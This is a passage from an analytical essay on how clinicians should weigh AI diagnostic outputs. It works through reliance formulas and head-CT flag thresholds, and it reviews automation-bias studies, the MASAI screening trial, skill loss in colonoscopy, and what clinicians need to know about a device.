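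q·s1 + (1 − q)(1 − s0)

For Dr. Ames this is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%. For Dr. Bell, whose s0 is 0.4 instead of 0.6, it is 74%. Always deferring scores q, or 70%. Dr. Ames has some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, since she accepts the right ones more often, but she would score higher by always deferring. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports rates similar to hers on one set of questions, where 77% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was right and 61% did when it was wrong.

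Judging case by case beats always deferring when (1 − q)(1 − s0) is greater than q(1 − s1), meaning that the clinician corrects the device's errors more often than she discards its right answers. Dr. Ames and Dr. Bell each discard 14 right answers, but only Dr. Bell meets this condition, correcting 18 errors to Dr. Ames's 12. With q at 0.7 and s1 at 0.8, the break-even value of s0 is about 0.53.

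In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive the same condition and call it human correction. The matching condition for the clinician to do better than she would by ignoring the device is that q·s1 is greater than (1 − q)s0. They prove that a clinician who keeps every answer on which she and the device already agree outperforms both herself alone and the device alone exactly when both conditions hold. A clinician who switches equally often whether the device is right or wrong cannot meet both conditions.

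The test gets harder to pass as the device improves. If the device is right in 90% of its disagreements with the clinician, and she rejects one in five of its right answers, she will be right in at most 82% of those disagreements even if she catches all its errors, compared with 90% if she always follows it. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies, and in four of them the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians in those four would have done better by always following the AI, though it was simulated.

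Both "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" seem to describe Dr. Ames. She would gain by deferring more, which suggests that she under-relies, but she wrongly accepts more outputs (18) than she wrongly rejects (14), which suggests that she over-relies. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found contradictions of this kind in published experiments. They therefore distinguish between the loss from following a device too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the advice more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have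 done little good.

### Acting on a flag that is probably wrong

The switching formula weights all errors equally, but in medicine they are seldom equally bad. Suppose a physician reads head CTs with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. She is as good as the device at finding bleeds and raises half as many false alarms. She sees no bleed on a scan, but the device flags one.

Among 10,000 scans at the hospital, 1,000 show a bleed. The physician misses 100 of these, and if her errors are independent of the device's, it catches 90 of the 100. She correctly clears 8,550 of the 9,000 scans without a bleed, and the device wrongly flags 855 of those. This kind of disagreement therefore arises on 945 scans, of which 90 show a bleed. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

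chance of a bleed = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5%

After her own reading, the chance of a bleed was about 1.2%. The flag raises it eightfold, but she is still right to think there is probably no bleed.

Whether she should act depends on the harm from each mistake. Suppose that missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as ordering a needless follow-up scan, and that the follow-up shows for certain whether there is a bleed. If p is the chance of a bleed, and harm is measured in needless scans, the expected harm is 20p from sending the patient home and 1 − p from ordering the scan. Ordering the scan is better when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Here p is 9.5%, so she should order it. Following up all 945 flags would lead to 855 needless scans, while dismissing them all would miss 90 bleeds, which is as bad as 1,800 needless scans.

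Grading reliance by outcome would yield 855 cases of over-reliance, all from the better policy. A physician can accept a flag without believing it, by writing "probably no bleed" in the notes and still ordering the scan. A flag also doesn't justify everything a confirmed bleed would. Stopping a patient's blood thinner can cause a stroke, so it requires a higher probability of a bleed than a second scan does. Treating a missed bleed as 20 times as bad as a needless scan is a value judgment, but following up is better at any factor above 9.5.

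### When the physician and the device make the same mistakes

These calculations assumed that the physician's errors and the device's are independent. In the earlier example of thin bleeds, the physician missed six of every ten bleeds that the device missed. If the device likewise misses six of every ten bleeds that she misses here, it catches only 40 of her 100 missed bleeds. The disagreement now arises on 895 scans, so the chance of a bleed is 40 in 895, or about 4.5%. That is just below the threshold of 4.8%, so she should no longer act on the flag, although neither her accuracy nor the device's has changed.

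Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. A streak caused by the patient's movement may lead both the physician and the device to report a bleed. If many of the device's false alarms are on scans she also misreads as bleeds, fewer remain among the scans she clears. Suppose this cuts the false flags among those scans from 855 to 600. The chance of a bleed is then 40 in 640, or about 6.3%, and she should act on the flag after all. Deciding whether to act on a flag therefore requires knowing which errors she and the device share, not just that their errors are correlated.

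The correlation can also change with how people work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people's errors were more similar to the model's when it assisted them. A physician who glances at the device's output before reading the scan may start to miss what it misses. If so, data from independent readings would no longer support a policy of following the device's flags.

### Following a rule without judging each output

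If errors are independent, the same arithmetic gives about an 18% chance of a bleed when the physician finds one and the device doesn't, well above the threshold. When neither finds one, the chance is about 0.1%. The best policy is then to follow up whenever either the physician or the device finds a bleed, a fixed rule that Campagner and colleagues call "diagnostic alertness". The table compares policies over 10,000 scans and counts each missed bleed as being as bad as 20 needless follow-ups.

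| Policy | Missed bleeds | Needless follow-ups | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the device alone | 100 | 900 | 2,900 |
| Follow the physician alone | 100 | 450 | 2,450 |
| Follow up if either finds a bleed, independent errors | 10 | 1,305 | 1,505 |
| Follow up if either finds a bleed, most misses shared | 60 | 1,305 | 2,505 |

If the two readers' errors are independent, following the rule causes much less harm than relying on either reader alone, and the physician doesn't need to be able to tell right flags from wrong ones. Like the rule of disagreement, this rule is a counterexample to premise 2 as stated.

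Fok and Weld accept that a rule based only on past performance can be appropriate, but note that it cannot make a person and an AI together better than the better of the two. This limit applies to a policy of always deferring to whichever has the better record. The either-finding rule is not subject to it because it uses both findings and gives misses more weight than false alarms. Judged by accuracy alone, the rule would look worse than the physician, because it is right on about 87% of scans and the physician alone is right on 94.5%.

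Judging each flag can still do less harm than the rule of following up every one. Suppose that Dr. Ames and Dr. Bell both read scans at this physician's level, and that each applies her earlier switching rates to the 945 disputed flags. Both act on 80% of the right flags and miss 18 bleeds, which count as much as 360 needless scans. Dr. Ames also orders 513 needless scans, for a total harm of 873, slightly worse than the 855 under the rule. Dr. Bell orders 342, for a total of 702. Her patients would therefore be worse off if the hospital made her follow the rule, while Dr. Ames's would be slightly better off.

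To use the rule, a physician still needs the kind of joint record that would justify proceeding when physician and device agree. Without that record, the physician cannot tell whether the table's third or fourth row applies, and in the fourth the rule does slightly more harm than ignoring the device.

### Where a rule breaks down

A rule can fail because the patients have changed. At the headache clinic, where only 2% of scans show a bleed, the same disagreement arises on 949 of every 10,000 scans, and only 18 of those 949 (about 1.9%) show a bleed. The clinic would order 931 needless follow-up scans to catch those 18 bleeds. With these error rates, following up the disputed flags is worthwhile only where more than about 5% of scans show a bleed. The physician could not tell from any single scan that the rule was failing.

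People are bad at noticing such differences. Von Felten and colleagues note that even physicians have mistaken a test's sensitivity for the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. An AI tool may make a related mistake. In their example, a screening tool trained during a dengue outbreak may keep overdiagnosing dengue when colds and influenza are far more common.

A rule can also fail for one unusual patient. In a classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula reliably predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The head-CT device could fail in this way for patients who have had brain surgery. If scarring led it to flag half of all such patients who have no bleed, and the other figures stayed the same, a patient whose flag the physician disagreed with would have a bleed only about 2% of the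 time. She should not follow up because of the flag alone. She can know about the operation without understanding how the device works. Fok and Weld make a similar point about photographers, who let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow.

A hospital can write the exceptions it foresees into the rule, but it cannot foresee them all, and the clinician has to judge the rest herself. Premise 2 is still partly true here, because a clinician who sees exceptions everywhere is back in Dr. Ames's position. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she does better than always following the device only if more than half of the outputs she overrules are wrong. If a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a needless scan, more than 20 of every 21 flags she dismisses must be false. About 90% of the disputed flags at the hospital are false, so a physician who dismissed them at random would usually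 be right but would still do more harm than one who followed up every flag.

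## Whether clinicians can tell when a device is wrong

Dr. Ames and Dr. Bell accepted the device's right answers equally often, but Dr. Bell rejected more of its wrong ones. Premise 3 is that clinicians who only partly understand a device cannot reliably reject its wrong answers while accepting its right ones. Many experiments relevant to this premise test for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

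### Errors planted in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included practice in critically evaluating their output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Their overall scores for diagnostic reasoning were also lower, at 73.3% against 84.9%.

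These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors. If the physicians given faulty advice got 90.5% right on the three cases with sound advice, they must have got only about 62% right on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so some of these physicians may never have seen the errors.

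The trial had no group working without the model, so it cannot show that physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis, that the trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Physicians can probably catch more errors than these did. A display that rated the reliability of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 percentage points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians with a similar design and a newer model.

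*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish experiment that compared physicians' diagnoses with and without advice from a device built on GPT-4o. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all of them difficult cases, and the device suggested diagnoses based on the conversation. The physicians saw the suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the software recorded the suggestions without displaying them. The device's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%). The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched it.

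| Device's leading suggestion | Match when hidden from the physician | Match when displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Physicians matched 57% of the device's wrong suggestions when they saw them and 40% when they did not, because they and the device tend to make the same mistakes. Only the difference of 16 or 17 points can be due to reliance on the device, and it was not statistically significant.

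Displaying a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, hardly more than displaying a wrong one. The similar increases don't show that physicians could not tell them apart, because they already agreed with most of the right suggestions and had fewer left to adopt. If seeing a suggestion never led a physician to abandon a diagnosis that matched it, then of the suggestions they would not have reached alone, physicians adopted about half of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones. That would mean they had a real but modest ability to tell the two apart. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the device.

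Physicians seem much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones in the rankings that Yan and colleagues collected. The main model of the three was agentic, meaning it could use tools such as a literature search. It answered 110 of the 315 cases correctly, and the physicians ranked it first on 105 of those. They also ranked it first on 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong, a rate of 23.9%, which Yan and colleagues call over-reliance. The study reports only 4.6% "AI aversion", its term for not ranking a correct answer first.

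The 4.6% does not measure how often physicians reject correct advice, because a correct answer counts as aversion whenever the physician prefers another model's answer, which may also be correct. By the same method, the physicians showed aversion to 52.9% of the correct answers from a version of the model without tools. It is more useful to know that 49 of the main model's 154 top-ranked answers, almost a third, were wrong.

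### False marks and missing marks on scans

A radiologist can check a device's mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, which should make errors easier to catch. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested this by having nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial device and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the device had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. The radiologists looked at the marks before the plain images. According to research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, this order makes physicians more deferential.

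The best-known earlier experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, used suggested ratings instead of marks. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table compares the results of the two experiments by level of experience. Its mammography figures come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

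| Experience | Falsely marked vessels rated "certainly" clear: without the device / with it | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion / wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 63% / 23% | 79.7% / 19.8% |
| Intermediate | 60% / 47% | 81.3% / 24.8% |
| Most | 63% / 63% | 82.3% / 45.5% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The three most experienced neuroradiologists were as sure of a normal vessel with a false mark as without one, though three readers are too few to generalize from. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. That experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Other experiments also measured accuracy without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes one, a simulation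 with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

The least experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study also gained the most from the device. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But with the device, they recommended a further MRI scan for 21 false marks instead of 9. Some of those recommendations may not reflect a mistaken belief, because two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

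When a device fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist has no flagged spot to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without a device. Without the device, their median sensitivity for the cancers it missed was 71%, but with it they found only 39% of them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but its result fits the case of the emergency physician who dismissed a faint line because the device had not flagged it.

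Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general claim. Experienced readers can sometimes reject a false mark, and the Spanish physicians probably adopted correct suggestions more readily than incorrect ones. The premise is most plausible when the output gives the clinician little to check, or when checking it takes as much work as making the diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a device as its output becomes harder to verify.

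The premise may also be mistaken in attributing the problem to partial understanding of the device. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. If physicians are no better at spotting a colleague's mistakes, they may lack knowledge of the disease or the patient, and knowing more about the device might not help much.

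A clinician may accept a correct output without judging it on its merits. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded why radiology residents changed their readings of mammograms after seeing a device's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the device drew their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the device over their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the device. Residents can use the output as evidence by looking at the mammogram again, but if they become more confident without doing so, a wrong output would have reassured them just as much.

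### Clinician alone, device alone and both together

If clinicians could filter out a device's errors and keep its correct outputs, the two together would do better than either alone. They did not in an early randomized trial of a language model, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources and 92% for the model alone. The trial did not establish why physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

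The pattern extends beyond that trial. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported in Medical Economics, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. Medical Economics also reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Premise 3 covers this error too, because a clinician who cannot tell which outputs are right will also reject some correct ones.

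Physicians may also underestimate how much better one model is than another. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians evaluate case analyses written by language models and by other physicians. The physicians saw models with higher scores on standard medical tests as more capable, but their view of a model's capability rose by less and less as the scores improved. This may be reasonable, because the tests leave out much of what matters in practice. But if better scores reflect better advice, physicians will tend to give the strongest models' advice too little weight.

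In the newer Spanish trial, by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 75% of consultations when they saw the device's suggestions and 65% when they did not. They were not allowed to look anything up in either condition, which probably made the device more useful than it would be in a clinic. There was no significant difference between the physicians with the device and the device alone.

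Averages like these can hide large differences between physicians. In the same trial, the quarter of physicians with the lowest unaided accuracy gained about 35 percentage points from the device, while the top quarter may have lost three, a change well within the margin of error. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. They also ranked the physicians by the same unaided consultations that served as the baseline, so a physician who had bad luck in those consultations would land in the lowest quarter and then seem to improve with the device, even if it didn't help her.

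The strongest evidence that clinicians and devices can work well together comes from breast screening. Sánchez reviews three reports of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Sensitivity was also higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial did not test the device alone or measure deaths from breast cancer.

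MASAI's results are compatible with the eye-tracking study, in which readers using a device found far fewer of the cancers the device missed. In a hypothetical example, a device marks 80 of 100 cancers and misses 20.

| | Found without the device | Found with the device |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cancers that the device marks | 60 | 75 |
| 20 cancers that the device misses | 14 | 8 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 83 |

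The radiologists become much worse at finding the cancers the device leaves unmarked, yet they find nine more cancers in total. A screening programme could reasonably adopt the device on these figures. But radiologists would miss cancers in six women that they would have found without the device, and each of those cases, seen on its own, would look like over-reliance. A good overall result therefore does not refute premise 3, because the programme can benefit even if its radiologists cannot tell when the device has missed something.

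### From experiments to hospital wards

Experiments differ from practice in ways that could make clinicians look better or worse than they are. One difference is that clinicians may have more time in experiments. The Pakistani physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, with no other patients waiting. An emergency physician on a night shift may have less time and more interruptions. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect ordinary time pressure to compound errors from automation bias. Devices may also lead clinicians to spend less time checking. The radiologists in the aneurysm study read about a quarter faster with the device, although nobody was rushing them.

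Errors are also much more common in experiments than in practice, because researchers need enough wrong outputs to measure their effect. In the studies above, typically between a third and two thirds of the outputs were wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined a related distortion using a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. By contrast, radiologists in the AI-supported group of MASAI found cancer in fewer than one woman in 150.

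A device that is rarely wrong misleads clinicians less often overall. If clinicians adopt 60% of wrong outputs, a device that is wrong in 30% of cases will mislead them in 18%, and one that is wrong in 2% will mislead them in 1.2%. This assumes that clinicians catch the same share of errors however rare they are, which may be false. Participants in an experiment who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious, whereas a clinician who has seen a device be right for months may stop checking it. In that case, the experiments overestimate how many patients are harmed by over-reliance but underestimate how likely a clinician is to follow any one wrong output.

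Clinicians at work also get feedback, which written cases usually lack, but it may mislead them. If the emergency physician follows up a false alarm, the second scan soon shows that the device was wrong. If she sends home a patient whose bleed the device missed, he may return when she is off duty or go to another hospital. She would then learn that the device raises too many alarms, but not that it misses bleeds.

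Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, note that clinicians typically respond to 6% to 45% of alerts from decision-support systems. Clinicians responded much more often to TREWS, the sepsis system in the study. Over two years at five hospitals, it produced 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. Of those evaluated, 38% were confirmed as sepsis.

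The rate at which clinicians override alerts does not show whether they judge them well. The head-CT device raises 180 flags per 1,000 scans at the hospital, of which 90 are right. A physician who dismisses the 90 false flags makes no mistakes, while one who dismisses 90 flags at random will send home about 45 patients with a bleed, yet both have an override rate of 50%. To tell these physicians apart, the hospital needs a reference diagnosis, an independent finding of who was bleeding. It often lacks one for patients whose flags were dismissed, because the physician had little reason to order another scan. The override record also leaves out the ten bleeds that the device missed, since those scans raised no flag.

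Clinicians had plenty of experience with the Epic Sepsis Model but could not see how badly it performed. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 88% of the time and might have concluded that the device was only a nuisance. But the alerts could not have shown her how many cases it missed. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and recognizing a poor device requires data on many patients.

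Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one community hospital in 2018 and 2019. None of them fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. They did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. They said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with the system. One emergency physician said it "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning what a doctor notices at the bedside.

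The interviews are better evidence of how clinicians think they use a device than of how they actually use it. The doctors said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment might have said the same. However, doctors using TREWS could check an alert by examining the patient for symptoms, because at clinicians' request the system raised alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. The Pakistani physicians could not do this because they had no patient to examine.

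### Loss of skill

Clinicians usually catch a device's error because their own examination suggests something different. If regular use of a device weakens their ability to examine patients without it, they will also become worse at noticing its mistakes. In the interviews about TREWS, one clinician worried that many people would follow a tool's instructions "and stop assessing".

Sánchez's search found only one study that measured such a loss directly, by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced a device that marks possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, on live video during a colonoscopy. Such devices clearly help while they are on. In one randomized trial of 685 patients, doctors using one found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed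 without the device in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

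The before-and-after design leaves other explanations open. The centres did not assign patients at random to colonoscopy with or without the device, so the patients examined without it in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas. A change in staffing or workload could also have lowered the rate. A comparison group of endoscopists who never received the device would have helped to distinguish these explanations from a loss of skill. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline lasts. Even if the device caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a mark. They could perhaps break that habit more easily than they could regain a lost skill.

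A decline of either kind would weaken fixed rules as well as case-by-case judgment. Under the rule of following up a head CT whenever the device or the physician finds a bleed, the two together missed 10 of every 1,000 bleeds when their errors were independent. If the physician's own sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the two together would miss 20. She might not notice the change, because the device would still flag most scans with a bleed.

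## What a clinician needs to know about a device

Two radiologists can each partly understand a device but be missing different facts about it. One knows how often it errs but not how it works, while the other knows how it works but not that its manufacturer never tested it on children. Premise 4, that clinicians only partly understand most of the devices they use, covers both cases. Whether it helps to excuse either radiologist depends on what she needed to know to make a better decision.

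### Six questions about one output

*Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra's thesis at the University of Oxford, discusses a device that diagnoses childhood diseases from electronic health records and highlights the entries that most influenced its diagnosis, such as vomiting or abdominal pain. In tests it did better than junior doctors and worse than senior ones. Mishra argues that a physician who has the diagnosis, the highlighted entries and the device's test results must still settle six questions before she can decide what to do with them. The table applies these questions to the head CT that the emergency physician misread. She saw a faint bright line on the scan, and the device that checked it raised no flag.

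| Question | For the unflagged head CT |
|---|---|
| What does the device recommend? | No flag appears, which she takes to mean "no bleed" |
| How does it explain this recommendation? | It doesn't; a device can mark the spot behind a flag, but an absent flag has no spot |
| How accurate is it in this case? | 810 of the hospital's 820 unflagged scans showed no bleed, but the device missed 30% of thin bleeds |
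| What does the explanation add to the accuracy figures? | Nothing here; a mark on a metal clip would have been a reason to doubt a flag |
| How does the device's standing compare with hers? | They may be equally good on average, but nobody has compared them on thin bleeds |
| How much weight should she give the output? | She gave it enough to dismiss the bright line |

"Standing" (Mishra's term is "epistemic status") means how far someone would be justified in relying on the device or the physician. Mishra thinks devices of this kind already provide the answers to the first two questions, and that the third can be partly answered from published accuracy. He describes the other three as relatively unexplored.

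He also makes the stronger claim that a physician who uses such a device cannot reach a decision without taking a stance on all six questions, even if she has never considered them. Suppose she finds the device's diagnosis unconvincing and treats the child according to her own. Besides using the recommendation, the explanation and the accuracy figure, she has treated the device's diagnosis as too weak to change hers. She might believe, for instance, that the highlighted entries add nothing to the accuracy figure, that she and the device are about equally accurate, and that a doctor may keep her own view when an equal disagrees. The emergency physician, by contrast, ranked the device's reading of the scan above her own when she dismissed the line because no flag had appeared.

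Mishra's claim is convincing for the sixth question and doubtful for the fourth and fifth. Every decision gives the output some weight, even if it is zero, so ignoring a device is also a way of using it. But a single decision is consistent with many answers to the other questions. A doctor who keeps to her own diagnosis may think the device inferior, or think it her equal and see no reason to defer to it, or be following a habit. Someone who wants to blame her for a mistaken belief about the device cannot tell from her decision alone what she believed.

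Mishra asks only that good answers exist and that physicians have access to them, so a physician does not have to work them out herself. He adds that nobody needs to answer the fourth and fifth questions if researchers compare whole strategies for using the device, such as always keeping one's own diagnosis or always moving partway towards the device's. If a hospital has made such a comparison and told its physicians to follow up whenever either reader finds a bleed, it has already answered the sixth question for them.

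### Four kinds of knowledge

To answer the six questions, a clinician needs to know how the device works, how well it performs, the limits of its intended use and how accurate the clinician is without it. A person can know any one of these without knowing the others. For example, the engineer who wrote the head-CT software knows how it works better than anyone at the hospital, but may not know how it performs on the hospital's ageing scanner.

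A physician can understand a device's mechanism to different degrees. They may know what data it takes in, which features it generally responds to, or why it produced a particular output. Opacity mainly makes the last of these hard to know. However many learned values a device combines, anyone can learn that it uses only the scan and not the patient's blood tests.

A clinician needs to know a device's error rates for particular groups of patients, and the patients, equipment and purposes for which the manufacturer designed and tested it. Mishra gives the example of a physician who uses the childhood-disease device on older patients without knowing that it was never meant for them. One sentence from the manufacturer would have prevented that mistake, without any explanation of the diagnosis.

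Whether a clinician should follow up a device's flag can depend on her own accuracy, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, the physician saw no bleed, the device flagged one, and following up was worthwhile if the chance of a bleed was above about 4.8%. With her sensitivity at 90%, the chance was 9.5%. If she instead found 98% of bleeds and everything else stayed the same, the chance would fall to about 2%, and she should keep to her own reading. If she found only 80%, it would rise to about 17%. Lowering the device's sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have a much smaller effect, reducing the chance from 9.5% to 8.6%.

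A physician needs to know how many bleeds she misses herself even more than she needs to know the device's sensitivity, but she rarely gets the feedback to learn this. Mishra suggests that doctors could start by placing themselves in one of the groups that researchers compared with the device, such as junior or senior doctors, though he admits that this is an imperfect proxy. Direct testing would be better. Doctors could also record how confident they are in each diagnosis, even if only as "certain" or "not certain", so that someone can check those ratings against the outcomes.

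Comparing the accuracy of the physician and the device leaves out what information each has. Mishra borrows a distinction from the philosopher Adam Elga between experts, who have both better information and better judgment, and gurus, who have better judgment but not necessarily better information. The head-CT device is at most a guru, since it has only the scan. The physician should therefore give its output more weight in deciding what the scan shows than in deciding what to do for the patient.

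### Which patients count as similar

A physician who asks how accurate the device is for this patient faces the reference-class problem. Every patient belongs to many groups, the device may have a different error rate in each, and the data do not determine which rate applies. Suppose the emergency physician's patient is 80 and takes a blood thinner, and the hospital can break down the 820 unflagged scans in its test. The intervals in the table show how far chance alone could have moved each figure.

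| Group | Unflagged scans | Bleeds among them | Share with a bleed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 820 | 10 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.2% |
| Patients over 75 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| Patients over 75 on a blood thinner | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.3% to 52.7% |

All three figures are correct, and the patient belongs to all three groups. If the physician relied only on the absence of a flag, she would send the patient home based on the first figure but order another scan based on either of the other two, since both are above the 4.8% threshold. Her own reading of the scan should then raise or lower the chance, but her choice of group determines the starting figure.

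Mishra answers that she should use the narrowest group for which the device's accuracy is available. That is good advice when the narrow group is large, but here it would rest the decision on a single bleed among eight patients. Statisticians often compromise by pulling the estimate for a small group towards the estimate for the larger group that contains it. For these eight patients, that might give a figure not far above 5%. There may also be no single narrowest group, as would happen if the hospital had figures for patients over 75 and for patients on blood thinners but none for the combination.

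The physician also has to know which group the patient is in. The device's 70% sensitivity for thin bleeds was the most alarming figure in the hospital's test, but she cannot know that a patient is in this group until she knows he has a thin bleed. She can only use groups she can recognize before the diagnosis, such as patients over 75. To use the finding about thin bleeds, she would have to know enough about the disease to tell which patients tend to get them.

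Some devices attach a confidence level to each output. Even when these levels are well calibrated, they are calibrated for a particular group of patients, and the clinician's patient may not resemble that group.

Doctors faced this difficulty long before AI. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) describes an "epistemic gap" between statistical findings, which average out unusual cases, and the individual patient, who may be one of them. Physicians narrow this gap with background knowledge. A doctor who reads that a drug helped 60% of the patients in a trial can ask whether those patients had kidneys as weak as her own patient's, and she has some idea why that would matter. A physician using the head-CT device can do the same only if she knows whose scans the manufacturer used and has some idea what makes the device more likely to misread a scan.

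### Reasons or a tested record

Philosophers disagree about whether a clinician also needs to know the reasons for an output. Funer describes two camps. One demands that users be able to understand in some way why an algorithm delivers a result. The other, in which he includes London as well as Durán and Jongsma, considers explanations overvalued and would justify a device by showing that it is accurate or reliable. London argues that medicine uses many interventions whose causal mechanisms nobody knows. Doctors long prescribed aspirin with only a rudimentary idea of how it works, and they still understand little more about how lithium treats bipolar disorder.

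Mishra belongs to the second camp, though he grants that explanations have some value. He compares two devices with the same record, only one of which explains its outputs. A device's past accuracy may not last, especially if it has in effect memorized the cases it learned from (overfitting). If the explanation shows that the device used the relevant features, the physician has some further reason to expect it to be right next time. But he argues that the problems people want explanations to solve are either misconceived or solvable in other ways. For example, a physician can learn whether a device's accuracy will last by testing it on new patients, without knowing how it produces its outputs.

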